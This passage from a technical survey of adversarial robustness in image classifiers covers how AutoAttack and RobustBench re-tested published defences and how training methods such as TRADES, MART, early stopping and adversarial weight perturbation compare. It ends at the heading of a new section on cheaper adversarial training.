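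| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Qin's group had tested their network with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. The two attacks gave results that differ by only 0.03 points.

For Mądry's network, Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 47.04%, three points above their own result. The PGD-20 test in the original paper had already given 45.8%, so the new attacks lowered the best earlier estimate by less than two points. The accuracy of Pang's network fell from a reported 31.40% to zero. A second network from Pang's paper, this one adversarially trained, fell from 55.0% to 43.48%.

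Each attack performed poorly on some network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy on Pang's network 89 points higher than the best attack did. FAB failed completely on Xiao's network, where Square Attack did best. Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

The re-test also changed the ranking of defences. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, seven had higher reported robust accuracy than Mądry's but turned out to be less robust. One of them had the highest reported robust accuracy, 68.7%, but scored only 36.45% in the re-test. Robust accuracy also fell for both CIFAR-100 networks, from 33.5% to 28.42% and from 28.1% to 18.95%.

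Defences with random components needed a modified test. Croce and Hein used the EOT method, averaging 20 gradients at every step, and omitted FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the class boundary that random variation can stop them from fooling the classifier. In all nine tests of such defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than reported, and in seven it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

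The comparisons are inexact because some original papers measured accuracy on only part of the test set. The sample also leaves out defences whose designers did not reply or could not supply a network, but neither limitation can explain differences of 30 points.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and Hein, with colleagues at EPFL and Princeton, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. An earlier website, RobustML, had collected designers' claims and relied on volunteers to attack the defences, but volunteers did so too rarely to keep it current. The RobustBench maintainers instead run AutoAttack on each network themselves. They admit a network only if it meets three conditions:

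- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. This excludes defences that round the input, because they call for gradient-free attacks, which are usually weaker, or for BPDA, which is hard to standardise.
- It always gives the same output for the same image. Random defences make gradients noisy, and robust accuracy needs a different definition if the answer can change between runs.
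- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

According to *RobustBench*, defences that break these rules and lack a mathematical proof of robustness often make gradient-based attacks harder but add little real robustness. Designers must also have a public paper and give the maintainers their trained weights, which can stay private. The maintainers may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified and may later remove it.

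Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 networks on the tracks for adversarial attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 |

Separate RobustBench tracks measure accuracy on common image corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. Tiny ImageNet has no track, so readers mostly rely on designers' own accuracy measurements for their networks.

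The leaderboard marks networks that used extra training data, because such data raises both natural and robust accuracy. In 2021, one entry that used synthetic images did not have this mark, only a note about the images under its title.

AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. The maintainers added this warning because of Xiao's network. When they gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had shown that the claimed 52.4% was false, but its own figure was still at least 11 points too high.

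The maintainers accept results from adaptive and other outside attacks and show the lowest accuracy in a separate "best known" column. An additional targeted attack lowered the accuracy of the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 from 66.58% to 66.56%. The maintainers also promised to replace AutoAttack if a new attack without adjustable settings consistently beats it on many networks with a similar amount of computation.

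Researchers can download many of the leaderboard's networks and test new attacks on them. Before the leaderboard, they mostly used two robust networks per dataset, one from Mądry's group and one trained with TRADES. In the public ranking of attacks against Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the top two attacks were only 0.03 points apart. Differences this small could come from tuning the attacks to that network.

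### Objections to a standard test

A designer can tune a defence, knowingly or not, until AutoAttack fails on it. The maintainers address this with the warning and the "best known" column. But the warning compares only the attacks inside AutoAttack, so it cannot detect a defence whose robustness all four overestimate. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, for example, did well under AutoAttack but lost most of that accuracy to attacks designed for it. The leaderboard would presumably have excluded this defence because it uses random noise. AutoAttack scores are therefore less reliable for defences that the leaderboard would not admit.

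The leaderboard's maintainers acknowledge that excluding whole types of defence may bias it. They preferred dependable results for fewer defences to a longer list with inflated scores, and they promised to relax the rules once reliable standard tests exist. Until then, the leaderboard gives no information about how strong the excluded defences are.

Another objection is that the nine target classes include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100 and nine of 199 on Tiny ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues argue that the highest logits also do not reliably identify the easiest targets. Suppose that, for a photograph of a lion, the logit for leopard is 2 below the correct one and the gap closes by 1 for each unit of change to the image. The logit for bear is 3 below, but that gap closes by 2 per unit. The attacker then needs 2 units of change to reach leopard but only 1.5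 to reach bear.

Their method, MALT, therefore divides each gap by the speed at which it closes:

score_j = (z_j − z_y) / ‖∇ₓz_j − ∇ₓz_y‖

It computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits, or for every class on a smaller dataset, and runs Auto-PGD towards the nine with the highest scores. The division is exact for a linear classifier under an ℓ2 limit. For a deep network, it relies on the gradients changing little between the original image and the adversarial one. Melamed and colleagues found ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack could not break but that were misclassified when an attack targeted the class with the 18th or 52nd highest logit.

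Such cases are rare. On four CIFAR-100 networks from the leaderboard, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points more than AutoAttack did. The objection is correct but has had almost no effect on the measured scores, at least for these networks. The tests did not include Tiny ImageNet, where nine targets cover a smaller share of the classes. MALT's main advantage is speed. It needs at most 1,900 passes per image and ran about 3.5 times faster than AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

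*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is an unrealistic test, because at 8/255 it alters images so strongly that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of them, and because it becomes less effective as image resolution increases. However, AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and Tramèr's group had already shown that an attack designed to do so can defeat the detector from *The Odds are Odd*. The criticism is about how well the benchmark represents real attacks, not whether a network withstands changes of up to 8/255. RobustBench's maintainers also say that a high score does not guarantee safety in use.

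AutoAttack is also too strong for some comparisons. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many kinds of image classifier, uses FGSM and PGD for its main robustness measure. AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks that were not adversarially trained to below 10% accuracy, which makes differences between them hard to see.

### Faster and stronger attacks

AutoAttack requires a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for a single attack that gives nearly the same result. Xie, Zheng and colleagues proposed the Probability Margin Attack (PMA) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024). PMA maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class, which for the photograph of the cat is 0.259 − 0.705 = −0.446. In a run of 100 steps, the first 25 use only one of these two terms and the rest use the difference.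 The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and shrinks smoothly.

They tested PMA on the ten CIFAR-10 networks then ranked highest on the leaderboard. PMA gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on two networks, the same on one, and a higher one on the other seven, by at most 0.37 points. It took about 3% of the running time. On eight CIFAR-100 networks, its estimates were 0.06 to 0.31 points higher than AutoAttack's. Ordinary 100-step PGD with cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy much more, by 2.2 to 6.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 to 5.5 on CIFAR-100.

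PMA's loss is computed from probabilities, so very large logits could make its gradient vanish, as they do for cross-entropy. This probably mattered little in these tests because adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident, but it makes PMA a riskier choice for testing an unfamiliar defence.

Xie and colleagues recommend running PMA together with targeted Auto-PGD. When the targeted attack used the DLR loss, the pair gave accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's on all ten CIFAR-10 networks. They report that the pair takes a quarter of AutoAttack's running time. They also combined 17 attacks, which gave accuracies 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine networks and 0.99 points below on the tenth, a defence listed as "Mixing". On most of these networks, AutoAttack's estimates are therefore close to the best that known general attacks can achieve, but all 17 attacks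 could miss the same adversarial examples.

Other researchers save time by shortening AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the Auto-PGD runs from 100 steps to 40 and shortened the test in other ways. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The paper argues that this does not affect its own comparisons, because every network faced the same test. However, an error of this size does affect comparisons between papers. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) claims to beat the strongest earlier method of fast adversarial training by 0.46 points, which is about the size of the error from the shortened test.

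On the networks in that second paper, FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed. A different set of attacks, which temporarily relax the limit on the change, gave an average accuracy of 50.44% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.45% under AutoAttack. FAB and Square Attack may therefore add little for ordinary adversarially trained networks. They matter most for defences such as Xiao's, and a tester cannot be sure whether a new network is one of these before running them.

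Some papers claim to beat AutoAttack but use different limits. *Frame the adversary* (2026) reports a stronger attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, but it multiplies its own attack's budget by a factor η while keeping AutoAttack's at the standard value, so the results are not directly comparable. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels. Its attack was significantly stronger than sAA, an established attack for that setting, in eight of 18 main tests and about equal in nine, but these results do not apply to ℓ∞ scores at 8/255.

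## From 2019: new training losses and robust overfitting

PGD-AT trains a network only on altered images and weights them equally. From 2019, researchers tried to raise robust accuracy by changing the training loss. When their networks were later tested with AutoAttack, some of the gains remained and others disappeared. Much of the improvement over Mądry's network came from stopping training earlier and from ordinary settings such as weight decay, and these changes help PGD-AT just as much.

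### TRADES: natural error plus boundary error

A network can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly while some allowed change still takes it across a class boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error into two parts:

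robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the earlier example with ten test images, natural accuracy was 80% and true robust accuracy was 30%. The robust error of 70% therefore consists of 20% natural error and 50% boundary error.

Natural error and robust error can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which points lie on a line from 0 to 1 and two classes alternate in intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the intervals makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack. The example proves that the conflict is possible, but photographs of different classes need not be this close together at a budget of 8/255.

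Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each error:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

It is zero when the two sets are equal. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much stable answers count in training relative to correct ones.

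Take again the photograph of a cat with logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, or probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Suppose the attack swaps the first two logits. The cross-entropy on the unaltered photograph is 0.35, and the divergence is

0.705 ln(0.705/0.259) + 0.259 ln(0.259/0.705) + 0 ≈ 0.45

With β = 1 the loss is about 0.79, and with β = 6 it is 3.02, most of it from the second term. If the network had instead classified the unaltered photograph as a dog, with the same swapped logits, and no allowed change to the photograph could change its output, the first term would be 1.35 and the second would be zero. Such a mistake adds to the natural error but not to the boundary error.

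The inner attack in TRADES searches for the image on which the network's output diverges most from its output on the unaltered image. Unlike the attack in PGD-AT, it doesn't use the label. At the unaltered image the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and a signed step wouldn't change the image. TRADES therefore first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, then takes ten signed steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031. Because the second term of the loss needs no label, TRADES can also compute it on unlabelled images.

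Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper limit on the robust error, and that no tighter limit holds for all data and all classifiers. They checked the limit on a network that distinguishes the digits 1 and 3, where it exceeded the measured value by less than 0.01. The proof covers only two classes and assumes an exact inner maximum, so the loss is a heuristic when used with ten classes and a ten-step attack.

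They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with PGD-20. Accuracies are in percent:

| β | Natural | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered natural accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because digits are easier to tell apart.

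With β = 6, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.9% natural accuracy and 56.6% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues measured 47.0% for Mądry's network under the same attack, so the new loss seemed to add almost ten points. A TRADES entry also won the Adversarial Vision Challenge on Tiny ImageNet against about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only the predicted labels and needed an average ℓ2 change 11.4% larger to fool the winner than to fool the runner-up.

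The PGD-20 test was slightly weak. Its 20 steps of 0.003 add up to 0.06, just less than the allowed interval's width of 0.062. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) found steps of 0.007 more effective. But a thousand steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so step length cannot account for much of the lead.

### MART: extra weight on misclassified images

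TRADES treats all training images alike. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether images that the network already gets wrong deserve different treatment. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified in unaltered form, along with an equally large set that it classified correctly. Then they trained the network again several times and changed the treatment of one set at a time:

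- Leaving the misclassified images unaltered made robust accuracy drop sharply. Leaving the correctly classified ones unaltered lowered it only a little.
- Replacing PGD with FGSM hardly mattered for the misclassified images but reduced robustness for the others.
- Adding a KL term like that of TRADES helped on both sets, and more on the misclassified one.

They concluded that the loss matters more than the strength of the attack for misclassified images, and built a method called MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) on this. Its loss is

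BCE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) · (1 − p_y(x))

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class on the unaltered image. The last factor is a soft version of the question whether the network misclassifies the image. BCE here means boosted cross-entropy, which adds a penalty on the strongest wrong class:

BCE(f(x′), y) = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max_{k≠y} p_k(x′))

For the cat photograph with swapped logits, BCE is 1.35 + 1.22 = 2.57. The KL term is 0.45 and its weight is 1 − 0.705 = 0.295, so with λ = 5 it adds 0.66. If the network had given the unaltered photograph a cat probability of only 0.259, the weight would have been 0.741, two and a half times as large. MART generates x′ with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, because attacking the KL term brought no benefit.

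Wang, Zou and colleagues measured the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under PGD-20 as 58.6% when trained with MART, 56.4% with TRADES and 52.7% with PGD-AT. They checked for gradient masking and found none of its usual signs.

AutoAttack nevertheless reversed the ranking. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares the three methods on the same architecture, with accuracies in percent:

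| Training | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 56.10 | 54.19 | 52.60 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 56.33 | 54.20 | 53.08 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 54.58 | 51.10 |

MART led PGD-AT by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.4 under the C&W loss, and it trailed by 1.5 under AutoAttack. Zhao's DDG network showed the same pattern. The PGD-AT baseline also scored 3.4 points higher here under PGD-20 than in the MART paper, so a weak baseline accounted for more than half of MART's original lead. TRADES kept a lead of only half a point, and its natural accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

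### Robust overfitting

The stronger PGD-AT baseline is due in large part to a discovery about training time. In ordinary training, accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or holds steady long after the network fits its training images almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this pattern does not hold for adversarial training.

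They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, test accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8%. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. This gradual decline differs from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can occur in training with one-step attacks.

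The same thing happened in every setting they tried. The table gives test accuracy under PGD, in percent, converted from the error rates in their paper:

| Dataset | Budget | Best epoch | Last five epochs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |

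Under the ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy falls by fewer percentage points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the fall is a larger share of the best robust accuracy (24% compared with 14%). On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, further training of a released robust network reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Because the decline begins soon after the learning rate drops, Rice and colleagues tried several more gradual schedules. These produced smoother curves that still turned downwards, and none peaked as high as the schedule with a sudden drop. Wider networks did better at both their best and final epochs, but the gap between the two remained at every width.

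### How much early stopping explains

The remedy is to keep the weights from the best epoch. With this change alone, PGD-AT reached 57.7% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% for TRADES. Under a slightly stronger PGD attack by Rice and colleagues, PGD-AT reached 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. Rice and colleagues describe their network as a WideResNet-28-10, while Zhang and colleagues report a WideResNet-34-10, so PGD-AT may have been at a disadvantage with the smaller network.

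TRADES had depended on early stopping from the start. Its code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a longer schedule, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The original comparison, in which TRADES led Mądry's network by ten points, was thus between a network stopped near its peak and one trained well past it. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over PGD-AT. The AutoAttack results above support this for TRADES, whose remaining lead is half a point.

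Rice and colleagues measured how much choosing the best epoch on the test images inflates the reported accuracy. When they chose the epoch on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images instead, a PreAct ResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers in a different order) reached 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% when they chose it on the test images. The bias is small here, and holding out 1,000 images is enough to avoid it.

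Early stopping usually results in lower natural accuracy, because natural accuracy continues to improve while robust accuracy falls. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 had 81.6% natural accuracy at the epoch with the best robustness and 83.7% at the end of training.

Rice and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting on the same PreAct ResNet-18, each with its best setting. Accuracies under PGD-10 are in percent:

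| Remedy | Best epoch | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |

The right-hand figure for early stopping is from the epoch chosen using held-out images. Cutout masks a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Both slowed the decline in robust test accuracy, but neither clearly improved it at the best epoch, and stronger versions left the network unable to fit its training images. Only extra unlabelled photographs substantially raised peak robust accuracy.

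### Adversarial weight perturbation

Robust overfitting produces a wide gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a PreAct ResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of attacked training images after 200 epochs, but only 43% of attacked test images. With ordinary training, the corresponding gap is always below ten points. The paper links the gap in adversarial training to how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

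To measure this, the researchers moved all the weights in a random direction and recorded the loss on adversarial images. They generated new images at every position, because images made for the original weights underestimate the loss at other positions. Two earlier groups had reused the original images and found no clear pattern. With new images, the loss was nearly flat around the weights until the best epoch, 103, and then became steeper as the gap grew. Training methods with smaller gaps, including TRADES, MART and early stopping, also had a flatter loss around their weights.

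A correlation of this kind does not establish that steepness causes the gap, so the next step was to flatten the loss on purpose. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second inner search, over the weights:

min over w of max over v of (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖x′_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε of L(f_{w+v}(x′_i), y_i), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

The change v is the same for all images in a batch, whereas every image has its own x′. Its limit is a fraction γ of the size of each layer's weights, because one can multiply a ReLU layer by 10 and divide the next by 10 without changing the network's answers, and a fixed limit would treat those two layers very differently. One update works as follows:

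1. Generate adversarial images with PGD-10 at the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and move them a short way uphill, to w + v.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + v, with the same adversarial images.
4. Return to w and take the ordinary downhill step with the gradient from line 3.

With γ = 0.005, a layer's weights move by at most 0.5% of their norm. Additional uphill steps helped little, so the method uses one, which lengthens training by about 8%. Random changes to the weights had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the loss as much, and changes that large made the network hard to train.

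On the PreAct ResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under PGD-20 at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.8% to 30.3% on CIFAR-100. At the best epoch the gains were smaller, from 52.8% to 55.4% and from 27.2% to 30.7%. Early stopping alone would therefore have provided most of the ten-point gain at the end of training, and AWP added about three points beyond that. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting. It also found that large weight perturbations lower even the best robust accuracy, presumably because the network uses capacity to resist them.

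AWP also raised the WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD-AT, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. Natural accuracy fell by half a point for PGD-AT and rose slightly for the other two. Five runs of each method varied by less than 0.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With AWP, MART scored about two points lower than TRADES under AutoAttack, although it scored 1.4 points higher under PGD-20.

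A flat loss is not enough for high robust accuracy. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of all the methods compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because when training stopped the network had learned to classify only about 60% of attacked training images. Similarly, raising γ to 0.02 gave the smallest gap between training and test accuracy but lowered both.

### Activation functions, smoothing and averaging

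Singla and colleagues traced part of the gap to the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. They ranked smooth activation functions by curvature, which they define as the largest value of the second derivative. SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e^−x), has the lowest curvature of the four they tested. In a two-layer network, the activation function's curvature directly affects how sharply the output bends as the image changes, and sharper bending can bring the nearest adversarial example closer to the image. They offer this argument as intuition and do not prove it for deep networks.

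They trained ResNet-18 with each function on 90% of the training images and used the rest to find the best epoch. Robust accuracies under PGD are in percent:

| Dataset | Activation | Training, end | Test, end | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8 | 24.3 | 25.8 |

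SiLU reduced the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33 points to 7, but almost entirely by lowering training accuracy. Its final test accuracy was no better than ReLU's, and its best epoch was worse. On CIFAR-100, SiLU prevented most of the late decline and ended 5.5 points ahead of ReLU, but a ReLU network with early stopping did just as well. Low curvature can therefore replace early stopping on CIFAR-100, but in these tests it did not make the best network more robust. Singla and colleagues saw the same regularising effect with LeakyReLU, which has a kink like ReLU but a smaller change of slope, so the effect does not depend on smoothness.

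Label smoothing spreads part of the correct class's target probability over the other classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Pang and colleagues tested it with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, a smoothing of 0.3 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.5% to 49.2%, and a smoothing of 0.2 raised WideResNet-34-10's from 52.2% to 53.0%. Gains this small could partly be chance, but accuracy rose on both networks and also under PGD-10, so a small real benefit is likely.

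Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average at test time, which smooths out changes in the weights late in training. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced robust overfitting by combining weight averaging with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from the softer outputs of another. Because that work combined the two methods, its result does not show how much each contributed.

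Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that a sufficiently large network can have almost no adversarial training error and still generalise well, provided that the classes are well separated, the data are of good quality and the perturbation budget is suitable. Some gap between training and test robustness is still unavoidable in their analysis. They constructed the networks in the proof by hand, so the result is no evidence that gradient descent will find them. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, widening the network did not remove the decline in test robustness.

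### Settings that move the scores as much as new losses

Early stopping does not account for the whole improvement in PGD-AT either. Pang and colleagues noticed that the PGD-AT networks of Rice's group were much more robust than Mądry's even without early stopping. They looked through the code and descriptions of more than twenty methods for CIFAR-10 and found few settings in common. Training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3.

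Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, mattered most. Mądry's group and the TRADES code used 0.0002, and Rice's group used 0.0005. A slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is larger than the gain reported for most new losses. Networks with less weight decay learned faster but overfitted more. Dropping their learning rate earlier, before overfitting began, did not eliminate the difference in robust accuracy, so weight decay does more than delay overfitting.

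This can be true alongside Rice's finding that an ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, does not cure robust overfitting, although the two seem to contradict each other. Rice's group compared accuracy at the end of training with accuracy under early stopping. Pang's group compared networks trained with different weight decay values, each at its best epoch, and too little weight decay lowers accuracy at that epoch.

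The table shows what other changes did to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Change from the default recipe | Natural | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Learning rate rises over the first 10 epochs | 82.45 | 53.43 | 48.26 |
| Budget rises over the first 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| Adam instead of SGD with momentum | 83.20 | 48.87 | 44.04 |
| AdamW instead of SGD with momentum | 81.68 | 46.58 | 42.39 |

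A gradual start made no real difference. The two Adam optimisers, which scale the step for each weight separately, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by four to six points but hardly changed natural accuracy. The effect of batch size depended mainly on the learning rate. With batches of 512 images, accuracy under PGD-10 was 50.7% at the usual learning rate of 0.1 and 53.4% at 0.4, about the same as with the default batches of 128.

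Pang and colleagues also compared activation functions at the best epoch. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.6% to 54.3%, while GELU lowered it to 52.2% and tanh to 49.1%. Some of these functions needed a tenth of the default weight decay, because the default made them much worse. If an experiment changes only the activation function, a drop in accuracy may therefore be due to unsuitable weight decay.

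With modern settings and early stopping, Pang's group measured 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD-AT on a WideResNet-34-10, close to the 52.6% in the AWP paper. Mądry's network, trained on the same 50,000 images with much the same loss, scored 44.0%. The difference of about eight points is larger than any gain from adding TRADES, MART or AWP to a well-tuned baseline. Pang's group also retrained TRADES with better settings and reached what was then the best AutoAttack result. They tested only on CIFAR-10 and warn that the best settings may differ on other datasets.

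### Different treatment for different images

Recent methods try to recover natural accuracy by attacking some training images less strongly than others. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues studied boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and lowered the training budget for these images to 0.8/255 or zero. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and natural accuracy could improve. When they lowered the budget for the other correctly classified images, the network lost much of its robustness.

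Researchers had disagreed about whether to give boundary images more or less weight. The new experiment supports giving them less weight, at least for the network tested. Its baseline also used misclassified images only in unaltered form, a change that had sharply reduced robustness in the MART experiments. The two studies used different networks and selected the images differently, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

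Wang and colleagues suggest that full-strength changes to boundary images contain no pattern that the network can learn, and only make the class boundary more jagged. They propose that a network's internal representation h should instead move in proportion to the change in the image:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ (h(x + Δ) − h(x)) for every μ between 0 and 1

Here Δ is the adversarial change, and applying a quarter of it should move the representation a quarter of the way. PGD-AT only trains the model to predict the same label throughout the ball and doesn't constrain how the representation changes between points.

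Their method has two parts. It trains boundary images with a smaller, fixed budget, and it adds a loss term called DICAR (domain interpolation consistency adversarial regularization). For each photograph, the algorithm does the following:

1. Make two versions, a and b, with random crops, flips or similar changes.
2. Attack both within the budget, which gives a′ and b′.
3. Blend the attacked versions into one image, λa′ + (1 − λ)b′.
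4. Penalise the difference between the network's output on this blend and the same blend of its outputs on a and b, λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b).

If the network gives cat a probability of 0.8 on a and 0.6 on b, then with λ = 0.5 it should give cat a probability of 0.7 on the blended image. The target is a graded probability rather than a hard label, and it applies both inside the two balls and between them. The term acts only on the final output, so it encourages the proportional movement inside the network indirectly.

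A theorem in the paper supports this kind of consistency term in a simplified model, where the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In this model, extra unlabelled samples close the gap between the limits on natural and robust error. Methods that apply the idea without extra data use altered copies of the training images instead of new samples. These copies are not independent, so the theorem does not directly apply to them.

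*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, revised in April 2026, introduces TART, a method that uses the direction of each attack to choose which images to replace with adversarial versions during training. It assumes that natural photographs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixel values. A change along the surface leads to another plausible photograph, while a change at right angles to it leads away from all of them. TART estimates the surface around each training image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and measures how much of each adversarial change runs along the surface. It then trains on the adversarial versions of the half of the batch with the larger values and on the original versions of the other half.

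Storing the estimates in advance limits the extra training time to 24%, but it rules out random crops and flips, because these would move an image to another part of the surface. The selection rule may also reduce robustness. In the paper's measurements on an ordinarily trained network, the loss was higher when less of the change ran along the surface. TART therefore tends to discard the adversarial images with the highest loss, which the inner maximisation is meant to find. Pang's tests of early-stopped attacks showed that PGD can understate the robustness lost by training with a weaker attack, so PGD results alone cannot establish how much robustness TART loses.

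## From 2019: cheaper attacks during training and catastrophic overfitting

The attack steps account for most of the computation in PGD-AT. From 2019, researchers found ways to train on adversarial images with a single attack step, or with no separate attack. These methods save a lot of time, but a model trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness.

### "Free" adversarial training

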